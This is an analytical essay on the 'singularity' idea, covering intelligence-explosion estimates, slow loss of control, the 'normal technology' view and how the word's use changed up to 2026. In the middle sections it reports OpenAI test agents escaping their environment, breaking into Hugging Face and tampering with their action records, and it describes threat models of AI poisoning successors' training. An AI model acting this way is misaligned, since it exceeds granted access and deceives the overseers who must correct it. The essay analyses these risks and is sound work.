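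The argument begins with an estimate by Chan and colleagues that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an error of up to a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million.

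They then use the standard growth model to calculate how fast progress could accelerate if AI did all the research. The averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI are λ = 1.40 for the effect of extra researchers and β = 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months.

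The value of λ is suspiciously high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although researchers usually get in each other's way somewhat. If λ is 1 and its ratio to β stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace still takes only about 23 months. The uncertainty about the ratio is more serious, because in two of the three subfields the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade instead of accelerating. Chan and colleagues also accept that past growth in computing power probably makes the ratio look too high.

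They acknowledge other obstacles. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation, or on how much the length of training runs will slow progress.

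If an intelligence explosion did happen, Chan and colleagues expect the most trouble where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

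Their argument about loss of control is that oversight weakens as AI takes over research, because people have fewer chances to find problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. A system with the wrong aims could then "poison" the training of its successors. Companies could use AI to watch AI, but nobody knows how to make that reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

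Chan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an incident at OpenAI. The company had told about 1,200 AI agents to complete hacking tests, each working alone. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

The incident supports three of the four premises to different degrees. The agents were capable enough to break out of a test environment, and they used that ability to gain access that nobody had granted them. They also used means their developers did not want, though this may show only that they were strongly driven to pass the tests, not that they had lasting aims of their own. But people found out, and the agents could still be corrected. In late September OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models,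 and resumed it on 1 October, so at least one company could still stop its own work.

One dramatic incident could be a fluke, but *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The cases make it hard to believe that developers reliably get the behaviour they want, but they do not show that AI systems are trying to gain power.

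Chan and colleagues also describe how an explosion could turn out less dangerous than they fear. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. Even generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI might also speed up safety research, and rivals might copy each advance quickly enough that no one gains a decisive lead.

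But waiting for clearer evidence is risky. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. An extreme explosion could therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures before they need them. They recommend that companies report how much of their research AI does, that independent auditors work inside some of these companies, and that officials be able to pause particular research jobs in data centres. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper, also mentions a speed limit on the growth of capabilities.

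In the inequality, reporting and auditing make R smaller by helping people notice trouble sooner, while a speed limit holds s down. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use such rules, if they are badly designed, to slow down every company except its favourite.

### Fast progress with obedient AI

Capability has already grown fast on a small scale without any loss of control. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, started with no knowledge of strategy and was far better than any human within three days. It stayed under control because its only objective was to win at Go and it had no access to anything outside the game. To keep control of a general system, people would need something like Good's proviso to hold, namely that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

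Serious dangers would remain even if AI were obedient. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists AI takeover, which requires AI to disobey, alongside problems that do not: new weapons, the concentration of power, the lock-in of particular values, the treatment of digital minds and the division of resources in space.

Concentrated power is the clearest example. Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, leak plans or work slowly. AI systems that did the same work and always obeyed would remove that check. Chan and colleagues similarly write that automating important functions of the state could reduce how many people's cooperation a ruler needs. Safety research that makes AI more obedient can therefore worsen this problem even as it reduces another danger. The size of the risk depends largely on whether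 the AI obeys the law or only the person giving the orders.

Speed adds to the danger because it can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two countries progress at the same rate, with one six months ahead. If both then progress ten times faster, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a country expecting its rival to pull ahead in this way might attack first. The prospect of an intelligence explosion could therefore cause a war even if the explosion never happened.

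MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of progress happening in ten. If events had sped up by the same factor, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev would have had to read reports, argue with advisers and exchange letters in that time without being able to think any faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we cannot leave all of these problems for an obedient superintelligence to solve, because some will arrive before it does and some opportunities will close early. For example, if one group has already seized power, a wise AI adviser would come too late unless that group were willing to give power back. This is a good reason to begin some of the work now, but it does not apply to problems that can safely wait, which may include most of the questions about space.

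### Losing control slowly

Humans could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano described two slower routes to this outcome and wrote that the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

On the first route, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people say they are satisfied than to help them live well. For a while, pursuing the measured targets also advances the real goals. Later, police systems keep complaints down by hiding failures and giving citizens a false sense of security, and companies keep profits up by manipulating customers and regulators. People notice that something is wrong, but the systems they would use to investigate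 and fix it also pursue measured targets at the expense of the real goals.

On the second route, some systems learn to seek influence because it helps them score well in training. They behave well as long as that is the best way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people cannot get control back. This route ends suddenly, but only after people have spent years handing over more and more decisions.

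*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, goes further and argues that humans could lose control even without influence-seeking AI. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, that reason would be much weaker, as it often is in countries that depend on oil revenue.

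The losses could reinforce one another. As people earn a smaller share of income, they have less money to influence politics. Governments that depend less on people may then pass laws that suit AI-run businesses, which would reduce people's income further. AI could also come to produce most of the news and entertainment, and so influence what people think about these changes. All of this could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

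That makes the premise about aims hard to apply. Each system's aims can match its user's while the economy as a whole moves in a direction nobody chose. Even thorough testing of individual models would not reveal the problem.

A gradual loss of control should be easier to prevent, since people would have decades to respond. They could tax AI, share out its profits, or require human decisions in courts and armies. Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that competition makes such measures hard to adopt. A company that keeps its human managers loses customers to a cheaper rival, and a country that keeps slow human officers may lose a war, so everyone can see the problem and still be unwilling to act alone. Yet competitors have sometimes agreed on limits, as countries did when they banned biological weapons, so the outcome depends heavily on politics.

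The scenario also depends on AI being able to replace nearly everyone, which has not happened. Nordhaus found that capital's share of American income had risen since 2000, as this argument would predict, but AI had little to do with that. It is also unclear who would lose control. The owners of AI might keep control for a long time, and the result would then be closer to the concentration of power that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear than to the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

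### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change with people still in control. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the laboratory need not cause sudden change outside it.

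These limits come largely from the need for safety. Epic sold hospitals a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars needed more than twenty years of development because no one could responsibly let them learn by crashing, whereas AlphaZero could learn chess by losing any number of games without harming anyone.

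"AI as Normal Technology" makes its main conceptual point about the third premise, arguing that what matters is power, not intelligence. It defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People have gained power mainly through technology, and AI is one more technology they can use. In a line quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper says that this distinction between capability and power refutes the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. It predicts that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI.

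dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes a diagram in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare two views of how a rise in capability could lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence treat the step from capability to power as more or less automatic, so they concentrate on controlling very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, through institutions, incentives and regulation that determine how much power AI gets.

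The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without involving their institution. The AI Futures Project also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay an intelligence explosion.

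Events have supported this last point. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The evidence about doctors is weaker. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe, so wide use does not show that power has moved to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

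The two sides also disagree about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no single scale can rank the intelligence of different species. The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of argument to conclude that no machine can ever be larger than a human. A long, thin snake may be hard to rank by size, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. This refutes the objection that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but it does not show that AI will exceed human intelligence by as much as a jet exceeds human size, or that its advantage would bring power.

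The AI Futures Project's reply is less convincing about power. The group expects companies with superintelligence to use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. That assumes a very capable system can persuade people who have reasons to refuse, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. The reply is more convincing when people have no wish to refuse. For example, a company racing its rivals will probably give a better AI researcher more computing power and freedom without being persuaded.

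Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power does not automatically follow from capability, but this protects people only if they are careful about what they hand over to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes their median expectation without giving probabilities, and they reject fast takeoff scenarios instead of planning for them. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Reporting rules like those Chan and colleagues recommend are a compromise that would impose a fairly light burden and produce evidence about which side is right. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that policy should reduce uncertainty.

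### Smith's objection to the debate

The economics writer Noah Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 he wrote that he had become increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have.

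Such a discussion can miss the danger Smith ranks first, which is biological attack. *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) calls it the most pressing issue facing humanity. Natural viruses kill people as a side effect of reproducing, but with AI's help someone could design one to kill. The wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks has convinced Smith that plenty of people would try.

The aims that cause the harm here are human, and the AI may be doing just what its user asks, so the argument needs no premises about the AI's own aims or its escape from control. Nor does the AI have to be superintelligent. It only has to be good enough at biology to give a malicious person the help they lack. If that level is close to what models can do today, the danger would remain even if self-improvement ended tomorrow. Naam's doubts about the feedback loop are therefore not grounds for concluding that AI is safe,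 and he does not draw that conclusion himself.

Speed still affects how bad the danger is. If models that can help design a pathogen arrive in 2027 and better vaccines and air filters take until 2032, the world is exposed for five years. Faster progress in AI could lengthen that gap. Smith's objection is strongest against people who think AI risk is worth taking seriously only if there will be an explosion. It is weaker against Chan and colleagues, who list biological attacks among the dangers that an explosion would bring forward.

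Williams reaches a compatible conclusion, though he doubts that superintelligence will arrive as soon, or change the world as quickly, as many in AI safety believe. He argues that the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. A sceptic who accepts this can still support much preparation. Better medical countermeasures, which Chan and colleagues want governments to fund, would be useful whether AI takes two years or forty to become superhuman at biology, whereas a speed limit on capabilities would do nothing if progress were already slow.

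## How AI safety researchers dropped the word and company heads revived it

For more than a decade, the best-known organisation working on the dangers of advanced AI had "singularity" in its name. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and AI safety researchers gradually stopped using the word. Leaders of the big AI companies have since revived it.

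### One name for two ideas

In 2006 the institute started a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford University with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* describes about 25 speakers over two days, on subjects from AI to regenerative medicine. In 2009 Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, began teaching graduates and company executives about fast-improving technologies at a NASA research park in California. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010) reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the university's first graduate programme.

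The institute used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, while the university used it to mean Kurzweil's accelerating change. A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, gave an example of the confusion this caused. A potential supporter had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. The post blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book for changing what most people understood by the word.

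Some replies supported a new name. One commenter had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name. Another thought that explaining the different singularities would not help, because outsiders would hear only "internal doctrinal squabbling". But a third doubted that the academic would have liked the institute's ideas under any name, and a fourth pointed out that the word also attracted clever people who enjoyed thinking about the far future. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted how many supporters the word won or lost.

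### The sale and the new name

The post's author thought the institute almost certainly would not change its name within a year. Then in December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org, so the institute had to find another name. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, said the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute began studying self-improving AI.

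MIRI (2013) said it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It chose such a plain name partly because researchers in its market research said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that its work might change over time. The staff also wanted a name that suited their move towards technical research.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) explains that move. For twelve years the institute had mostly worked on building a movement, and it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them. It put most of the money from the sale into a fund for a research team. It had also just held a week-long mathematics workshop with four participants, including Yudkowsky and Christiano.

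None of these announcements rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, and MIRI said its mission had not changed. The sale made the name change final, but the LessWrong post shows that the institute had been considering a new name for months before Singularity University announced the purchase.

### Bostrom's narrower vocabulary

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) avoided the word "singularity" because, he wrote, people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopianism, suggesting a coming golden age. Most of these meanings and associations had nothing to do with his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead.

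A writer can keep the word and deal with its many senses by choosing one, as Chalmers did in 2010. The utopian associations are harder to remove, because some readers react to the word before they reach the definition, as did the AI researcher who answered the institute's summary with a critique of Kurzweil.

Bostrom's book opens with the history of economic growth, but he put little weight on it because he thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. He cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. After another change of similar size, it would double about every two weeks. Bostrom's main argument does not depend on this pattern, so refuting Kurzweil's curves would not undermine it.

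Alignment researchers had mostly stopped using "singularity" by the time AISafety.info wrote its guide to these terms. They wrote about intelligence explosions and takeoff instead, and in 2026 "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) became common in debates about the leading companies. One of the more specific terms is "sharp left turn", which MIRI's Nate Soares uses for an event in which an AI system's abilities quickly extend to many new fields but its alignment, the match between its aims and what people want, does not. This can happen without recursive self-improvement.

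### A process and an event

The narrower terms did not replace everything people had used the old one for. On Twitter, the AI security researcher Jeffrey Ladish asked whether "singularity" was still useful. He had noticed people using it less when they discussed the future of humanity and did not understand why, since many of them still thought an intelligence explosion likely. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered with a set of definitions:

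- **Rapid capability gain:** AI goes from having little impact to having an enormous impact, and does so fast in absolute terms.
- **Hard takeoff:** a rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous.
- **Intelligence explosion:** a hard takeoff that happens through recursive self-improvement.

Under these definitions every intelligence explosion involves a jump, but Christiano expects an explosion without one. Bensinger's only term that covers what Christiano predicts is the very general "rapid capability gain". The researchers had given up the ambiguous word "singularity" but had not yet agreed on terms to replace it.

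Ladish appreciated the distinctions, but "intelligence explosion" sounded to him like a process, and he wanted a word for the outcome. Soares replied that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it. He traced this use to Vinge's observation that the arrival of superintelligence obscures our view of what follows. So at least one senior figure at MIRI was still using the word years after the institute had dropped it from its name.

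Another participant suggested that people had abandoned the word because Kurzweil's version, in which abundance would quickly replace scarcity, was far too optimistic. Bensinger disagreed. He objected that Kurzweil claimed to know when particular technologies would arrive without any good way of knowing, and that Kurzweil rejected several of Yudkowsky's theses, including that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Bensinger had no objection to optimism as such, and he expected an even sharper transition than Kurzweil did.

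### The rapture of the nerds

Others noticed a religious tone in talk of the singularity before Bostrom did. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", referring to the moment when, in some evangelical teaching, Christ takes believers up to heaven. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes the line in its entry on the singularity. The novelists Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow later adapted the joke for the title of a book, which the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* discusses. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* made the comparison seriously, concluding that the singularity was nothing more or less than this rapture.

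Geraci (2008) worked out the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI*. He identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, bodies limit what people can learn and eventually die. Technology creates a better world in cyberspace, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines. Both men also write about bringing back the dead by simulating them.

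The comparison fits Kurzweil and Moravec well, but it fits Good much less well, since he promised nobody eternal life and thought the explosion might exterminate humanity. In the apocalypses Geraci describes, God, or evolution in the modern version, has already guaranteed a happy ending. Researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop trying to build it have no such guarantee.

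*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) repeats the joke as "the rapture of the geeks" and adds objections that don't depend on religion. One is that technology companies have shown little sign of wanting to share their privileges with the rest of humanity. This is a good objection to a forecast of universal abundance, but it makes a forecast of concentrated power more plausible.

Geraci thinks the resemblance matters whether or not the predictions are accurate, because religious hopes affect which technologies people pay for and welcome. By 2007 a committee of the US Congress had published a report that discussed the Singularity. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, though he advertised the survey on a robotics website, which may have attracted unusually keen readers. He contrasts this with Japan, where Buddhist and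 Shinto ideas helped people accept robots without any promise of escape from the body. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, still draws on Geraci's work to interpret the technology industry's promises.

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord made a stronger accusation in an abstract on Singularity Hypotheses (2011), the blog for a book of essays. They called belief in the singularity fideistic, meaning held on faith without adequate evidence. A reader of the blog thought this was true of a great many such beliefs but not all. Since 2011, measurements from inside AI companies have given some support to the claims about acceleration and feedback, but none to the hope of uploading minds.

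LessWrong users discussed the accusation in the thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*. The thread was about Stross's attempt to trace transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, back to a Russian religious thinker. One commenter replied that if the Bringsjords thought the singularity improbable, they should simply give their arguments against it. Another said the religious origin mattered only if modern transhumanists still shared the thinker's mistakes.

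The reply is correct. People can believe something because it comforts them and still be right, and the idea's resemblance to a faith does not show that any of Good's premises is false. The religious reading is more useful as a reason to check for wishful thinking. For example, forecasters who hope that AI will save them from death might tend to predict that it will arrive just before they expect to die. The Singularity Institute reported a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 predictions and did not find it. According to a later note on the report, the study's findings rest on an error in the data, so the question is still open.

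Writing about Bostrom's book, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence called the singularity a new religion for the areligious, but he also argued against the idea itself, using machine tools as his example. Early engineers turned screw threads by hand. Once machines made the threads, engineers could build more precise tools, which made still more precise machines. But each improvement was harder than the last, and no cutting tool can remove a single atom, so the machines never became perfectly accurate, though someone watching the early progress might have predicted such a singularity.

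Lawrence's example challenges Good's assumption that the process will keep repeating, though it does not show where the limits of AI lie. He also suggested a limit set by the world rather than the machine. Uncertainty in some forecasts grows so quickly that more computing power does not improve them beyond a certain distance into the future.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the word new prominence with his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He announced that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman's claim was weaker. He wrote that existing tools would help researchers build better AI. He distinguished this from a system rewriting its own code without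 human help, but still called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described other feedback loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more data centres and robots eventually build more robots.

Vinge used the idea of a horizon to say that the future was hidden, whereas Altman predicted a good deal of what lay beyond his. He expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He predicted that in the 2030s intelligence and energy would become extremely abundant, but people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but thought that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable".

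Altman's picture of the growth curve is close to Kurzweil's. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". An exponential has no point where it suddenly turns upward, so the curve cannot show that anyone has crossed a horizon. A black hole gives him a better comparison, because a person falling through the horizon of a very large one would notice nothing special at that moment. But that person could never get out again, and Altman does not argue that AI development has become irreversible.

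In the essay, Altman wanted the industry to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country had too much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thanked him in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* for stating his views but accused him of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. This is a fair criticism of the essay's tone. Altman lists alignment as a step in a plan and does not say what should happen if superintelligence arrives before that step is complete.

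### "In the singularity"

Altman went further in July 2026, on the podcast *Relentless*. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that he had waited for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, leading to rapid progress that people may find difficult to control fully. The reporter's explanation includes the claims about feedback and speed and at least a hint of loss of control, but the remarks ABC quotes from Altman do not define the word.

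A few days before Altman's statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A reader who saw both stories could easily conclude that Altman was announcing a loss of control, when he was expressing delight.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and he published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Unlike Altman in July, he explained what he meant by the singularity. He said researchers and science fiction writers had long forecast that AI would drastically speed up scientific and technical progress, until people found it hard to keep up, and had called this the singularity. He said 2026 had brought convincing evidence that "it has now begun".

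Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but Clark's definition leaves out the greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge thought would make this necessary. It requires only that AI greatly speed up progress, which many capable but limited systems might do together. Clark also gave his audience of economists and bankers a fairly clear model of the future, telling them to expect faster progress across science, great wealth and potentially great peril.

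As evidence, he described AI's contributions to famous open problems in mathematics, its use in designing viruses and drug candidates, and its operation of laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These examples show that AI can do valuable scientific work, but they do not measure the pace of science as a whole, which his definition concerns. He acknowledged that research productivity has been falling for half a century, and new discoveries in several fields do not show that this decline has ended. His evidence is therefore better support for a forecast that science will speed up than for the claim that the singularity has already begun.

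Clark also co-wrote the September white paper on the dangers of an "intelligence explosion". Three weeks later, he spoke of the singularity to a general audience and focused on the benefits. He said in his newsletter that this focus was deliberate and that he would write more about the risks. He also acknowledged that he both describes AI progress and helps bring it about. Like Altman, he helps lead a company that gains when investors believe such announcements.

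### "On the eve"

In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman placed the singularity slightly in the future, saying that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman expected the next generation of models to invent things nobody could have invented before, from new chips to, perhaps, space elevators. Altman thought the order of these inventions would be very unpredictable but called the trend certain.

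He was much less cheerful about self-improvement than he had been about the singularity in July. He was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how fast and how far AI could go. He said he regretted reaching this conclusion because he naturally favoured faster technology. A week earlier, he and Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

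The table compares the four statements. "No" means the speaker did not make the claim when he described the singularity, not that he denied it.

| Claim | Altman's essay, June 2025 | Altman's podcast, July 2026 | Clark's lecture, October 2026 | Altman's podcast, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback | Yes, in an early form | No | Yes | As a possibility |
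| Speed | Unclear | No | No | As a possibility |
| Height | Yes | No | No | As a possibility |
| Unpredictability | Only for particular discoveries | No | Only in a quotation from Vinge | Only for the order of inventions |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | No, though he fears a bad outcome |

Altman was unclear about speed in the 2025 essay, writing both that superintelligence was close and that people and machines would merge slowly. In the other statements that give "singularity" any meaning, acceleration is the most consistent element. That meaning had led the Singularity Institute's supporters to look for another name, because they were tired of hearing about Kurzweil's curves when they wanted to discuss self-improving machines.

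Altman's last two statements conflict if taken literally, because he described the singularity as under way in July and as about to begin in December. He may have meant a period the first time and an event the second, much as Ladish and Soares distinguished the process from the outcome. His change of mind about limits is easier to interpret. A government official deciding whether to regulate self-improvement would learn more from his doubt that it would go well than from either date.

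## Whether one word for all the claims helps or misleads

Two news reports published on 7 December 2026 quoted Altman's remark about "the eve of the singularity" but explained the word differently. Stanciuc described the singularity as the point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, described it as a turning point at which AI advances so rapidly that it "transcends human control and comprehension". Altman had argued in the same interview for limits that would keep people in control, but someone who read only the second article could think he was announcing that people were about to lose control of AI.

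### The case against the word

The objection to the word can be put as an argument:

1. "Singularity" joins several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.
2. People who use one word for all of them tend to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the rest.
3. They also tend to treat the refutation of one claim as a refutation of the rest.
4. So the word makes people's beliefs about AI risk less accurate.

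Few people would dispute that the claims are logically separate. The premises about how people reason are harder to establish, because nobody seems to have tested them in an experiment. There are individual cases of both errors.

Sanders's article is one example of how evidence for one claim can be taken as support for another. Altman based his remark on the inventions he expected from the next models, a forecast about acceleration and perhaps about height. If the singularity is defined to include loss of control, the same forecast seems to support a much more alarming conclusion.

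Clark gave a milder case in *Import AI 467*, a summer 2026 issue of his newsletter. He described an experiment in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents handled the engineering well, but the papers' human authors graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both. The agents had settled on a few lines of research too early and had trouble abandoning those that were failing. Clark discussed the experiment under the heading "the singularity could be delayed".

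The experiment is evidence about feedback, since an AI system that cannot choose good research directions will struggle to improve AI without help. It provides little evidence about the other claims. The same issue reported that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Those solutions suggest that the singularity is getting closer if it means a drastic speeding-up of science, as Clark defined it to the International Monetary Fund in October. His analysis was more careful than the heading, because he wrote that creativity affects how soon AI development could become fully automated.

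In the clearest case of the opposite error, an AI researcher responded to the Singularity Institute's summary by criticizing Kurzweil's curves. The story is second-hand, but it shows how an objection to Kurzweil's forecasting method can end a conversation about a different danger.

A critic can also reject the singularity as a whole and still accept the claim that matters most for safety. Grba defines the singularity much as Kurzweil does, as a benevolent merger of human and machine intelligence, and groups it with human-level AI and superintelligence as vague speculation. He also criticizes work on existential risk, arguing for instance that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge. Yet he finds it plausible that engineers may irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful AI systems that lack strong enough controls. This is a version of the loss-of-control claim that doesn't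 depend on a merger or superintelligence.

Disputing Kurzweil's dates is a particularly poor way to refute AI risk, because even some defenders of the singularity reject the reasoning behind them. Transpolitica argues that extrapolating the growth of computing power to 2045 is useful for raising public awareness but not for detailed forecasting. It notes that software doesn't improve along a smooth curve, one breakthrough can open the way to many others, and progress depends on a stable society. If 2045 passes without a singularity, that will count against the extrapolation, but it won't show that AI systems are safe.

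### The case for keeping it

The best defence of using one word is that the claims may share a cause. If AI becomes able to do all the work of AI research, progress could speed up, AI could far exceed human ability, and people could find it harder to predict or correct what it does. Altman said in December that he wanted to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people so that they could still understand it and make good predictions. He added that things people can't understand may also be harder to control. If he is right that greater intelligence relative to people makes AI harder to predict, and therefore harder to control, then one word for all the claims describes the world better than a list of separate claims.

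Defenders can also repeat Ladish's point that "intelligence explosion" names a process, not an outcome. This does leave a small gap in the vocabulary, but "after superintelligence" fills it for most purposes and at least makes clear which claim the speaker is assuming.

Historians use "Industrial Revolution" in a similar way, to cover factories, steam power, the growth of cities and a lasting rise in economic growth, which did not all arrive at once. Many early British cotton mills, for example, ran on water rather than steam. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that British output had grown much more slowly in this period than earlier estimates suggested. Another economic historian, Rondo Cameron, called the term a misnomer, but most of his colleagues kept it because the changes were connected and historians need a way to refer to them together.

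But historians of the Industrial Revolution had hindsight. Arnold Toynbee's lectures made the term common in English in the 1880s, when many of the changes it covers had already taken place in Britain. Scholars could check which changes had happened together, and revise their account when new figures appeared, without giving up the name. People who use "singularity" are naming a group of changes before they know whether those changes will happen together, or at all. Unlike Toynbee, they also have to make decisions about the technology in the meantime.

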